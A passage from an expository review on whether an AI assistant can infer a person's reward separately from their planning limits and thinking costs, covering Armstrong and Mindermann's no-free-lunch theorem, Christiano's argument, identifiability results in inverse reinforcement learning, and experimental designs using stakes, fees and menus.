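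| Banerjee and colleagues | Known | Habits of attention inferred | Simulated drivers | Habits of attention |
| Zhu and colleagues | Known | Memory loss inferred | Simulated agents | Memory loss |
| Zandonati and colleagues | Inferred | Fixed | People giving demonstrations | Goal |

When an algorithm is given either a person's reward or their planning limits and correctly infers the other, this shows that the behaviour contains enough information for the inference and that the algorithm can extract it. An analyst needs nothing more when the given part really is known, as with chess players who are trying to win. However, success at each of these tasks separately is not evidence that an analyst could infer both the reward and the limits together. In the two-option example from the previous section, an analyst who knew either v or c could recover the other exactly, but many pairs of values fit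 equally well when neither is known.

The same kind of trade-off appears in Evans and colleagues' results when they infer value and discounting together. Beth's long route to the café is most probable when the café's value to her and the strength of her discounting are in balance. If she valued the café much more, she could have walked past the donuts without giving in, unless she also discounted the future more steeply. Her route is therefore consistent with a range of combinations of value and discounting.

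Evans and colleagues regard this as a reason to model the limits, since a model that includes several explanations can represent uncertainty about which is right. In the slow-road example, suppose the analyst allows for a driver who never compares roads and always takes the familiar one. For such a driver, ten trips on the slow road are equally likely whichever road he would prefer if he compared them, so the trips don't change the odds between the two rewards. The analyst still doesn't know what the driver wants, but no longer has to conclude at 22,000 to 1 that he wants the slow road.

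## Why behaviour alone may never separate cost from value

Once an analyst allows for a driver who never compares roads, the analyst cannot tell from ten trips on the slow road which road he would prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, concluded that an analyst who allows for every possible kind of driver can learn nothing about the reward from behaviour alone. The paper is theoretical and uses no data from people or simulated agents. It assumes that the analyst knows the environment and exactly what the person would do in every state, so the only unknowns are the reward and how the person plans.

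### Any reward can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann define a planner as a function p that takes a reward R and returns a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner covers everything that connects what a person wants to what they do, including their biases, forgetfulness and limited foresight. Examples of planners include a search five moves deep and a search that always picks the worst option. The analyst looks for a pair (p, R) that produces the observed policy.

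Their first theorem is that, for every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof is short:

1. Take any policy π and any reward R.
2. Define a planner that returns π whatever reward it receives.
3. Given R, this planner returns π, so the pair fits the behaviour.
4. The argument used no property of R, so it works for every reward.

This is a "no free lunch" theorem, a name for results showing that no method of learning succeeds without assumptions about the problem.

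Suppose a driver takes the slow road in dry weather and the fast road in rain. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" explanations that would fit him, or anyone else:

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the observed policy and ignores the reward | 0 for everything | He wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He always does exactly what he wants |
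| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He always does what he wants least |

Any sensible explanation also has a mirror image. Say the driver likes scenery, dislikes skidding and plans fairly well. Let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of the reward and then runs p. Given the reversed reward, it returns

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

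so a driver who dislikes scenery, likes skidding and plans perversely would behave in the same way.

Even if a person plans perfectly, their behaviour leaves some ambiguity about their reward, such as its scale, but an assistant can usually ignore this. A reversed reward, however, would make the assistant do the opposite of what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the damage by regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one. They use a theorem from Everitt and colleagues (2017), which shows that if every reward remains possible, any policy the assistant adopts could have at least half of the largest possible regret.

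To see why, take the reward with the largest gap, D, between the values of the best and worst policies. The value of the assistant's policy lies somewhere in that gap. If this reward is the true one, the assistant loses the distance to the top. If the reversed reward is the true one, the best and worst policies swap places and the assistant loses the distance to the bottom. The two losses add up to D, so at least one is D/2 or more. For example, if one road is worth 1 and the other −1, and the assistant doesn't know which is which, it can do no better than toss a coin and lose 1 on average.

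### Why more environments do not help

More environments help identify a perfect planner's reward, but only if the analyst knows that the behaviour is optimal. If the planner is unknown, each new environment adds another policy that the pair of planner and reward must fit, and the degenerate pairs can fit it too. The copying planner copies whatever the person does there, and the mirror-image pair makes the same prediction as the original in every environment, including untried ones.

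Under the softmax rule, for example, the probabilities in a single choice depend only on β times the reward, and βR = (−β)(−R). An agent with β = 2 who values an apple at 3 and a pear at 1 picks the apple 98% of the time. An agent with β = −2 who values the apple at −3 and the pear at −1 does the same. Offering other fruit would not separate the two. An analyst rules out the second agent by assuming that β is positive, usually without mentioning it.

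A Bayesian analysis has the same difficulty. The probability of the behaviour given a reward is an average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The analyst cannot compute this without P(p), the prior over planners. If the prior gives p and −p equal probability, the sums for R and −R contain the same terms in a different order. If R and −R were also equally likely at the start, they stay equally likely after any amount of data.

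### Why simplicity does not settle it

The degenerate pairs look contrived, and scientists normally dismiss contrived explanations by Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation that fits. For example, 531 could follow 2, 4, 6, 8, but "add 2" is a shorter rule than any that leads to 531. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that Occam's razor fails for planners and rewards.

They measure a pair's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair in a given programming language. A simplicity prior then gives more weight to pairs with shorter programs, typically halving the weight for each extra bit.

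Suppose the simplest planner and reward pair that fits the person takes a program of a million bits. We can extend that program to run the planner on the reward, store the resulting policy, build a planner that always returns that policy, and attach a reward of zero. If these instructions take 100 bits, the copying pair is at most 100 bits more complex than the simplest pair. Similar additions produce the other two degenerate pairs. Turning a sensible pair into its mirror image takes only two sign changes, so a sensible pair and its mirror image are also nearly equal in complexity.

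The argument so far shows only that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation we would accept is much more complex, because it contains information about the person's mistakes that is missing from the policy. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable explanation has to state how much of each price was a mistake. In the degenerate pairs, the person either never makes a mistake or makes the same one at every step, which takes almost no information to specify.

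People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite differences between American and Indian explanations of the same behaviour, disagreement about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and participants who changed their answer after hearing an argument. They infer that an explanation of someone's behaviour also contains information about the person giving it. They add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to extract preferences from behaviour without finding one. These reasons don't prove the claim, which the paper calls a conjecture.

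Other measures of simplicity do not obviously help. A prior that also penalises slow programs doesn't penalise the copying pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting only the complexity of the reward permits the copying planner, whose reward is zero. Limiting only the complexity of the planner permits a reward for "whatever he does", which needs only a trivial planner. Requiring the two to be about equally complex rules out all three, but a pair could still meet that requirement if the planner copied the policy in some states and the reward favoured obeying it in the others.

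### The same argument with thinking costs

Thinking costs can make it impossible to infer what a driver wants from his choices alone, even if he is rational throughout. The same problem arises if he might want the opposite of what he chooses, but few people would believe that.

Suppose before taking action a in state s, a person has to work out how to do it, at a thinking cost c(s, a). They choose the course of action with the highest total reward minus total thinking cost. For any policy π and any reward whose values lie between −1 and 1, let the cost be 0 for each action in π and M for every other action.

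With a discount factor γ, the total reward of any course of action lies between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ). In any state, following π is therefore worth at least −1/(1 − γ), and departing from it is worth at most 1/(1 − γ) − M. The person will follow π whenever

M > 2/(1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9, a cost of 21 is enough. The reward could have been anything, so behaviour does not restrict it when the thinking cost can vary freely with the state and the computation.

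Thinking costs can also explain choices that are partly random. A softmax driver with β = 1 who takes the slow road 73% of the time acts as if the slow road were better by 1 after subtracting any thinking costs. If the fast road gives him d more reward, a thinking cost of d + 1 for considering it explains his choices. The same choices therefore fit a cost of 2 if the fast road is better by 1, a cost of 6 if it is better by 5, and no cost if the slow road is better by 1.

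A simplicity prior would not reliably remove these explanations. The list of costs may be long, but a short rule generates it from the policy: "zero if he does it, 21 otherwise". By Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, the resulting explanation is only slightly more complex than the simplest one.

The construction depends on each action needing its own computation. Suppose instead that thinking only reveals what the options are worth, and the person then takes the best-looking one without further computation. High costs can then explain why they never examined an option, but not why they would choose an option they had examined and found worse than another. Choices between examined options therefore still restrict what the reward could be.

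### When the cost is a single number

The problem is smaller if every comparison has the same cost, c. Suppose the driver thinks there is a probability q that the fast road is better by d, and otherwise expects to stay on the slow road. Comparing the roads has an expected benefit of qd and a net value of qd − c. If he always acts optimally and never compares them, we learn only that c is at least qd. If he decides by softmax with a known β, the frequency of comparison reveals the net value, n, and therefore

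c = qd − n

This is a straight line, like the one in the two-option example. With q = 0.2 and n = −0.5, the driver could have d = 5 and c = 1.5, or d = 10 and c = 2.5, or d = 20 and c = 4.5. The value of d can still be almost anything, but each value now goes with only one cost.

Suppose we also observe the driver when q is 0.5, and the net value of comparing is 1. If c is the same in both situations, subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.3d = 1.5, so d = 5 and c = 1.5. If c can differ between situations, each new observation adds one equation and one unknown, so adding more situations never removes the ambiguity. Many models lie between these two extremes of one cost for everything and a separate cost for every computation.

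Costs might instead depend on the kind of computation, with one cost for reading a map and another for a test drive. Two map-reading situations with different values of q would identify d and the cost of reading a map, and one test-drive situation would then identify the cost of a test drive. This works because the cost of reading a map stays the same while the value at stake changes.

A sceptic can object to that assumption without proposing a separate cost for every situation. Suppose the driver finds a comparison more stressful when it is more likely to matter, so that it costs c₀ + kq. Its net value is then

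qd − (c₀ + kq) = q(d − k) − c₀

Observing the driver at every possible q would identify c₀ and d − k, but not d itself. A driver with d = 5 and k = 0 would behave exactly like one with d = 8 and k = 3. The model has this problem even with only three unknown numbers, because it allows the cost to change in step with the value.

### Christiano's argument about mistakes

AI researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* by asking what an inferred reward is for. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to use these to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He considers this far from solved, even for a person making simple decisions in a toy world.

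Christiano argues that a system that only has to match a human expert can copy the expert without using the reward. The reward becomes useful when the system should do better than the expert. The system must then separate the behaviour it should keep from the mistakes it should discard. The model of errors provides the information for this, so Christiano calls it "the main affair."

People usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of the expert would also reproduce the expert's mistakes. Better accuracy can't show whether the driver loves the scenery or finds comparing roads too much effort, because a model based on either explanation can predict every trip correctly. Yet an assistant using the first model would leave him alone, while one using the second would compare the roads for him.

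Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains where people are approximately rational, such as driving from one point to another, but he doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. He also expects that describing how people depart from rationality would be about as hard as describing their behaviour completely. This is a judgement, and it may be too pessimistic for some specific limits on rationality. Jacob and colleagues, for example, measured chess players' search without a complete model of the players, but they knew that the players wanted to win.

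*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions the more basic assumption that people approximately maximise a reward, because their cognition is limited and they construct preferences as they go. If that assumption is wrong, there may be no true pair of planner and reward for the analyst to recover.

### Can plausible planners exclude the degenerate pairs?

One reply is that nobody proposes to consider every possible planner. The models in the previous section all use planners that respond to the reward and tend to choose better options over worse ones. This restriction excludes the copying planner and the perverse one, and Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem no longer applies.

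Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour that an observer cannot derive from observation alone. An assumption about planners is empirical if some possible behaviour would count against it. The assumption that a person looks no more than five moves ahead can be empirical if we already know what the person wants. The assumption that a person usually chooses what is better for them is not empirical, because we would first have to know which options are better. Almost everyone regards the effect of social security numbers on the prices people will pay as a bias, but a taste for paying prices close to one's own number would produce the same purchases.

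People often agree about one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share normative assumptions. They are hopeful that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, would let an analyst infer the rest.

Excluding perverse planners is reasonable and in practice resolves the worry about reversed rewards, but it helps much less with thinking costs. A driver who gains 5 from the fast road, with a thinking cost of 1.5 for comparing roads, is just as rational as one who gains 10 with a thinking cost of 2.5. Both respond to rewards and avoid waste, so no general test of good sense would exclude either. To choose between them, the analyst has to assume something about how large the cost is or what makes it change.

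Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who holds a very strong poker hand and must decide whether to call Bob's bet or fold. She may want to win money and believe, based on the cards, that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. She calls in both cases, even though her rewards are exact opposites. Evidence from inside the agent might help distinguish the two explanations.

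If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when the estimate is high or when it is low. The theorem is about what *Learning human preferences* calls "black-box" knowledge, which covers what an agent does in every circumstance but not its internal workings. Even with the program, we would have to know that a variable called "probability of winning" represents that probability, and the parts of a human brain have no such labels. We might also watch Alice play when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice for a human Alice, but only because we already make many normative assumptions when we interpret other people.

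### Does the result depend on the programming language?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, but for some pairs of languages that number is arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that in a language designed for the purpose, the right explanation would have the one-character program "0" and all its rivals would have enormously long programs. Their result therefore covers only "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list have short programs.

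A reviewer of the conference draft of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) objected that the result means little if the constant is large. The draft proved only that the degenerate pairs were among the N simplest, where N grew exponentially with the constant. The reviewer also found the assumption about the complexity of the right explanation poorly supported, but raised the paper's score after reading the authors' response.

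Even a small constant matters under a simplicity prior. If reversing the planner and the reward adds 10 bits, the prior favours the original pair over the reversed pair by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1. This advantage doesn't settle the sign of the reward, because it depends on the language in which the planner and reward are written. In a language with a built-in command for finding the smallest number and none for finding the largest, the perverse planner could be the shorter one, and the same prior would favour the reversed reward. Designing a language to favour human-like explanations builds the normative assumption into the language.

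The language is an even weaker guide to costs. The pairs d = 5, c = 1.5 and d = 10, c = 2.5 differ only in their two numbers, and how many symbols it takes to write those numbers has nothing to do with the driver.

### Would the argument apply to physics as well?

Another objection is that the same argument would count against using simplicity in physics, where most people think it helps to find the real laws. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, much as the analyst combines a planner with a reward. Physics has degenerate explanations too: the laws might list everything that ever happens, with no initial conditions, or the initial conditions might contain the whole list while the laws do nothing. Both are only slightly more complex than the simplest explanation, for the same reason as before.

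This objection exposes a gap in the argument. We build the degenerate pairs from the shortest program for the policy. If that program runs the right planner on the right reward, the right pair is slightly simpler than the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need to show that the right pair is more complex than the behaviour it produces. Showing that human planning and values are complex isn't enough, because human behaviour is complex too.

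Their best answer is that the right pair determines both the policy and the size of the mistake in every state. A program that determines both must be longer than one for the policy alone, unless a short calculation can recover the mistakes from the policy. Nobody has found such a calculation, which is some evidence, though not strong, that none exists. The conjecture that simplicity favours the degenerate pairs is therefore in doubt. Neither the theorem that any reward can fit any behaviour nor the near-tie between a pair and its mirror image depends on this conjecture.

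Physics and preferences also differ in what happens if we choose the wrong explanation. Reversing every sign in a physical theory, in both the laws and the initial conditions, gives the same predictions, and the choice of notation harms nobody. Reversing both a person's reward and the planner that turns it into actions also leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, but an assistant acts on the reward alone, so the reversal changes what the assistant does.

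The other difference is that physicists can watch the same laws operate on many initial conditions. They can drop a ball from one metre and then from two, and a "law" that only lists the first result fails on the second. With a person, we see what their planner does with the one reward they have, and we can't give them a different reward and watch them plan again. An experimenter can come closer by paying them different amounts for the same choice. But to treat the payment as a known change in reward, the experimenter has to assume how much the person values money and that the larger payment doesn't change the cost of thinking.

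## Why varied stakes, fees and menus can separate cost from value

An experimenter willing to make those two assumptions about payments can break the tie in the two-option example by changing the payoffs. In that example, a good B is worth v and looking at it costs c. A person with v = 8 and c = 2 looks as often as one with v = 6 and c = 1, because the net value of looking, (v − 5)/2 − c, is −0.5 for both.

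### Changing the stakes and charging a fee

Multiply every payoff by s, so that A is worth 5s and a good B is worth sv, and suppose that looking takes as much effort as before. The log-odds of looking, meaning the logarithm of the chance of looking divided by the chance of not looking, are then

β[ s(v − 5)/2 − c ]

Doubling the payoffs raises the net value of looking to 3 − 2 = 1 for the person with v = 8 and to 1 − 1 = 0 for the person with v = 6. At β = 1, the first now looks 73% of the time and the second 50%.

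If we plot the log-odds against s, we get a straight line with slope β(v − 5)/2 and intercept −βc. Since β multiplies both, the line gives the ratio of the value of looking to its cost, but not the size of either. To find β, the experimenter can charge a known fee f for each look, in the same units as the payoffs. (An imposed wait would do the same job if we knew what a second was worth to the person.) The log-odds become

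β[ s(v − 5)/2 − c − f ]

and each unit of fee lowers them by β, whatever v and c are. A fee without a change in stakes reveals β and the net value of looking, but it doesn't reveal how that net value divides into v and c. The table gives the chance of looking for three people who are indistinguishable at ordinary payoffs.

| Person | Ordinary payoffs | Doubled payoffs | Ordinary payoffs, fee of 1 |
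|---|---|---|---|
| v = 8, c = 2, β = 1 | 38% | 73% | 18% |
| v = 6, c = 1, β = 1 | 38% | 50% | 18% |
| v = 6.5, c = 1, β = 2 | 38% | 73% | 8% |

An analyst who varied only the stakes would confuse the people with v = 8 and v = 6.5. An analyst who varied only the fee would confuse those with v = 8 and v = 6. With both changes, all three come apart. Write L for the log-odds at ordinary payoffs, L₂ for doubled payoffs and L_f for the fee of 1. Then

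β = L − L_f

v = 5 + 2(L₂ − L)/β

c = (L₂ − 2L)/β

For the person in the top row, L = −0.5, L₂ = 1 and L_f = −1.5, which gives β = 1, v = 8 and c = 2.

This makes v and c identifiable, but they are still hard to measure. With 100 choices in each of the three conditions, the standard error is about 1.4 for v and 1.0 for c, so the data could hardly rule out v = 6 and c = 1. Cutting those errors to a tenth would take 10,000 choices per condition. Spacing the stakes and fees more widely would also help, up to a point.

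### What has to stay the same

The derivation assumes that the thinking cost doesn't depend on the stakes. Suppose instead that it is c + ks, because people find a decision more stressful when more depends on it. The log-odds become

β[ s((v − 5)/2 − k) − c − f ]

and the data reveal only (v − 5)/2 − k. Someone with v = 9 and a cost of 2 + 0.5s looks exactly as often as someone with v = 8 and a constant cost of 2, at every level of stakes and fee. This is the sceptic's argument from the previous section about costs that rise with the chance that thinking matters, moved from probabilities to payoffs. It isn't far-fetched, either. Held (2025) lists stress among the conditions that earlier experiments found to shift people between planning and habit, along with mental load and time.

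The temperature must not depend on the stakes either, but the experimenter can check this. If people choose more carefully when more is at stake, so that β rises from 1 to 2 when the payoffs double, someone with v = 7 and c = 1.5 would produce the same three percentages as the person with v = 8 in the top row of the table. The experimenter can tell them apart by also charging the fee when the payoffs are doubled. The person with v = 8 would then look 50% of the time, and the person with v = 7 only 27%.

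The third assumption is that doubling a payoff doubles its value to the person. If doubling the money multiplies its value by only 1.5, the person with v = 8 and c = 2 has a net value of 0.25 at the higher stakes. The formulas then return v = 6.5 and c = 1.25, which are both too low.

There is also the practical problem that an experimenter can't double B's value to someone without knowing what that value is. One way to avoid both problems is to carry out the person's choice only some of the time. If a choice takes effect with probability one half, the expected value of every payoff halves, whatever v is, but the effort of looking stays the same. The experimenter then has to assume that people value a half chance of something half as much as the thing itself.

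This assumes that the person weighs the cost of thinking. Suppose instead that someone has a fixed planning budget and looks 38% of the time at both stake levels. The slope is zero, so the formulas give v = 5, and the analyst would wrongly conclude from this fixed limit that the person values a good B no more than A.

### Paying for the right to choose

Economists have found another kind of variation by asking people what they would like to choose from. If we ask the person with v = 8 and c = 2 what sum they would accept in place of B, without looking at it first, they will say v/2 = 4, so we can infer that v = 8. We can then ask what they would pay for a menu that contains a sure 10 and a double-sized B, worth 16 or 0. Looking before choosing gives (16 + 10)/2 − 2 = 11 on average, so the menu is worth 11. It would be worth 13 if looking took no effort, so the thinking cost is 2.

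Ergin and Sarver proved a general result of this kind in 2010, in *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation*. Their decision-maker is unsure of their own tastes and can think about them, at a cost, after receiving a menu and before choosing from it. The value of a menu is

V(menu) = max [ E(value of the best option after thinking) − cost of thinking ]

where the maximum runs over the available ways of thinking.

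The telltale sign of a thinking cost is that people want to know which menu they will face before they start thinking. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the person gets the menu above or just the sure 10. If they hear the result first, they look only if they get the menu, and expect (11 + 10)/2 = 10.5. If they must decide whether to look before the toss, looking gives (13 + 10)/2 − 2 = 9.5, so they don't look and get 10. They would therefore pay up to 0.5 to hear the result first. Someone who could look without effort would pay nothing, because they could look before the toss and lose nothing by it.

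Ergin and Sarver showed that if a person's ranking of menus has this property and meets some technical conditions, the ranking determines the costs of the different ways of thinking, apart from the choice of scale. It also determines the tastes that thinking might uncover, but only in a form that combines how likely each taste is with how strong it is.

De Oliveira, Denti, Mihm and Ozbek did the same for information about the outside world in 2017, in *Rationally Inattentive Preferences and Hidden Information Costs*. They recover the cost of any given body of information from what people would pay for menus:

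cost = max [ value of the menu if that information were free − value the person gives the menu ]

with the maximum taken over all menus. In our example, the menu of an ordinary A and B has a shortfall of only 6.5 − 5 = 1.5, because the person wouldn't look. The larger menu has a shortfall of 2, which is the true cost. A menu on which the person would not bother to look therefore gives only a lower bound.

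In both models, ignoring an unwanted option takes no effort, so nobody would pay for a smaller menu. Someone who does pay to have B removed may be avoiding thinking that they couldn't help doing if B were available. Ortoleva modelled this kind of aversion in *The Price of Flexibility* (2013). Suppose that having B available forces a person to look at it. The ordinary menu is then worth 6.5 − 2 = 4.5 to the person with v = 8 and c = 2, who would pay 0.5 to have only A. But the person with v = 6 and c = 1 would also pay 0.5, because the menu is worth 5.5 − 1 = 4.5 to them. The payment shows that thinking has a net cost, but the analyst still needs other menus to work out v and c separately.

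People also shrink their menus for reasons unrelated to thinking. In Evans and colleagues' example, Beth takes a detour to keep the donut shop off her menu because she expects to give in to temptation if she passes it.

In principle, the identification results require a complete ranking of menus, including many that nobody would meet in ordinary life. The person must also rank them without effort and correctly predict how hard the later thinking will be. Someone who wrongly expects a tax form to take ten minutes will pay for a menu of tax schemes as if choosing from it took little thought, and the analyst will recover the expected cost of thinking instead of the real one.

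### Recovering the cost when the reward is known

*Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2015) requires much less data because it assumes that the analyst already knows the reward. The analyst also knows the true state of the world on every trial and records how often the person chooses each option in each state.

Suppose a person wins a prize for correctly saying which of two pictures contains more red dots, and each picture is equally likely to be the right answer. They are right 70% of the time when the prize is worth 5, and 80% of the time when it is worth 10. At the smaller prize, going from 70% to 80% would have gained them 0.5 on average, and they did not make the effort, so the extra accuracy costs them at least 0.5. At the larger prize, the same improvement gained them 1 on average, and they made the effort, so it costs them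 at most 1. Testing prizes between 5 and 10 would narrow the range.

Caplin and Dean proved that two conditions are necessary and sufficient for choices to fit some cost of information. First, the person could not do better by changing their answers, given what they seem to have learned. For example, someone who says "left" should not be wrong most of the times they say it. Second, the person could not do better overall by swapping the information they gathered between decision problems. In the dot task, this means that accuracy must not fall as the prize grows. An analyst can therefore reject the model without knowing the cost in advance, but could not reject a model whose planner fits any behavior.

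The method measures thinking costs in the units of reward that the analyst assumed. If the person values the prizes at half of what the analyst assumed, the extra accuracy costs between 0.25 and 0.5, and the model fits the choices just as well. The method can therefore measure thinking costs in an experiment whose rewards are known, but it can't estimate both the costs and the rewards at once.

| Source of variation | What the analyst observes | What the analyst must assume | What comes out |
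|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | How often the person thinks, at two or more levels | Cost and temperature don't change with stakes | Ratio of value to cost |
| Fee | How often the person thinks, at two or more fees | What the fee is worth to the person | Temperature and net value of thinking |
| Stakes and fee | Both of the above | Both of the above | Value, cost and temperature |
| Menus (Ergin and Sarver; de Oliveira and colleagues) | Rankings or prices of many menus | The person foresees their own thinking, and ranks menus without effort | Value and cost |
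| Prizes (Caplin and Dean) | Choices in each known state of the world | The reward | Bounds on cost |

### Several environments and several agents

Computer scientists have studied how many different situations an analyst needs before the reward is the only unknown left, in a similar problem without thinking costs. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divided the ambiguity into two parts. One is only a matter of representation, such as the reward's units and zero point. The other arises because an agent's behaviour in one environment can be optimal for several rewards that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. An analyst who chooses the environments can eliminate this second part.

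When the analyst can choose any dynamics for a fixed set of states and actions, the number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically. For example, if the best state has a reward of 1 and the worst has a reward of 0, the analyst can locate a third state's reward by offering the agent a choice between that state and a lottery over the best and worst. If the agent prefers the third state to a 50% chance of the best, that state's reward is above 0.5, and the next lottery can offer 75%. Each choice halves the range, so ten choices locate the reward to within a thousandth. When only a fixed list of environments is available, Amin and Singh show that picking the most informative environment at each step is close to the best possible strategy.

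But their agent is always optimal. A person with a thinking cost will stop comparing the third state with the lottery once the difference is too small to be worth the effort, and will choose some default instead. The analyst takes each answer as a true preference and so halves the range in the wrong place.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, allowed for randomness by assuming a softmax agent with a known temperature. They showed that the policy in one environment leaves one number per state undetermined. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 unknown rewards, but the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 30 independent numbers. The analyst can pick any long-run value for each state and find exactly one reward that produces both those values and the observed policy. If the analyst also observes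 behavior under the same reward with a second discount factor, or in a sufficiently different environment, only a constant remains undetermined.

Observing drivers with two different discount factors lets us separate a road's benefit today from its benefit tomorrow. Suppose one road is better than another by x today and by y in its consequences tomorrow. The choices of a driver with discount factor γ reveal x + γy. If two drivers share the same reward, and the one with γ = 0.5 reveals 3 while the one with γ = 0.9 reveals 5, then 0.4y = 2, so y = 5 and x = 0.5. Changing γ changes only the weight on the future, just as changing the stakes changes the weight on v.

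*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a test that a computer can run. The test combines the two environments' dynamics and discount factors into one matrix and counts its independent columns. With 10 states, the matrix has 20 columns, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the count is 19. Restricting the reward, for example to a weighted sum of a few known features, makes identification easier.

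They also found a case in which no number of agents is enough. Suppose nothing the agent does affects part of the state, such as the weather. A driver may hate rain, but since neither road brings it on, his hatred of rain itself lowers the value of both roads by the same amount. Even the choices of a thousand drivers in a thousand cities would not reveal it. This gap matters little to an assistant that only picks roads, but it would matter to one that could move the driver to a drier city.

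These theorems don't directly cover thinking costs, but looking at B is also an action, so we can treat its cost as part of the reward. Changing q, the probability that B is good, then changes the environment. As long as A is the better choice without looking, the net value of looking is q(v − 5) − c, so moving q from 0.5 to 0.6 separates the tied pairs, much as changing q separated value from cost for the driver in the previous section.

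Varying q, the chance of good news, separates cost from value only if the cost of looking doesn't depend on what the person finds. Suppose that for someone with v = 6, looking costs 2 when the news is bad and nothing when it is good. The net value of looking is then q − 2(1 − q) = 3q − 2. It is also 3q − 2 for someone with v = 8 and a constant cost of 2, so varying q cannot tell the two apart. In the first case, the average cost of looking falls from 1 to 0.8 as q rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The setting of Cao and colleagues excludes this, because the reward for a given state and action must be the same in every environment. Whether people mind looking less when they expect good news is an empirical question that the theorem cannot settle.

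Yao, Pan and colleagues came closer to the problem of unknown limits in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024). Their agents share a reward but have different discount factors, which the analyst doesn't know. More rewards fit the observed behaviour when the discount factors are unknown. If the two drivers above had γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.8 instead, the same observations would give x = 1 and y = 5. Yao and colleagues developed algorithms that find a shared reward and a discount factor for each agent that together reproduce everyone's behaviour, and tested how well the learned reward carries over to new settings. Even a correctly recovered low discount factor could mean either that the agent doesn't look far ahead or that it doesn't care much about what comes later.

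### Choosing a task that reveals the limits

If some situations are more revealing than others, a researcher can search for the best ones before recruiting participants. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) did this for a planning task called Mouselab. The player sees a tree of hidden rewards, each equally likely to be −4, −2, 2 or 4. Each click reveals one reward for a fee of 1. The player can stop clicking at any point, and then takes a path from the root to the end of a branch.

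Each simulated player planned 1, 2 or 3 steps ahead and could remember 2 or 5 revealed rewards. The analyst knew the rewards, the fee and the temperature, and had to infer only these two limits, which are planning budgets.

To score a tree, Dubey and colleagues simulated players with known budgets, computed how probable each budget was given their clicks, and measured how far these probabilities had moved from the initial ones. The average movement is the expected information gain. For three equally likely horizons, it would be 1.10 if the clicks always revealed the horizon. The table gives the results for trees with two branches at each step and a memory of 2.

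| Depth of tree | Information gain, 5 rounds | Right horizon, 5 rounds | Right horizon, 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 0.258 | 60% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.394 | 65% | 72% |
| 5 | 0.495 | 69% | 79% |
| 6 | 0.522 | 72% | 83% |

All three kinds of player behave alike in the smallest tree, so their choices there can't help the analyst tell them apart. In the deepest tree, five rounds yield less than half of the possible information, even though the only unknown is one number with three possible values.

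Dubey and colleagues also inferred horizon and memory together, choosing among six combinations. They identified the right pair in 88% of simulated datasets with a tree of depth 5, 80% with depth 4, 65% with depth 3, and 17% with depth 2, which is no better than guessing. The tree of depth 5 gave the most information about five of the six kinds of player, but trees of depth 3 or 4 gave more information per click, which matters when participants get tired.

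They report that the smallest tree was always enough to identify one kind of player, those with horizon 1 and memory 2, and suggest that small tasks are enough for simple strategies. The result is probably an accident of the scoring. The clicks in that tree left all six combinations of horizon and memory equally probable, so a program that breaks ties by picking the first combination on its list would identify those players every time and get all the others wrong. The overall success rate of one in six fits this explanation.

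Since the scoring takes a lot of computation, Dubey and colleagues trained a neural network to predict it. The network ranked the trees correctly, but so did the rule "pick the largest tree". The network was also much worse than exact calculation at identifying the right horizon and memory (46% against 88% at depth 5). Tasks that differed in more than size would test the network better.

The same approach could help an analyst choose stakes for the two-option example. The people with v = 8 and v = 6 look equally often at ordinary payoffs. Their rates of looking differ by 23 percentage points when payoffs are doubled, by 30 points when they are tripled, and by only 12 points when they are multiplied by six, because both people then look nearly every time. Very high stakes make the two people harder to tell apart for the same reason that Banerjee and colleagues could learn little from how drivers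 treated parked cars.

### Do people think more when more is at stake?

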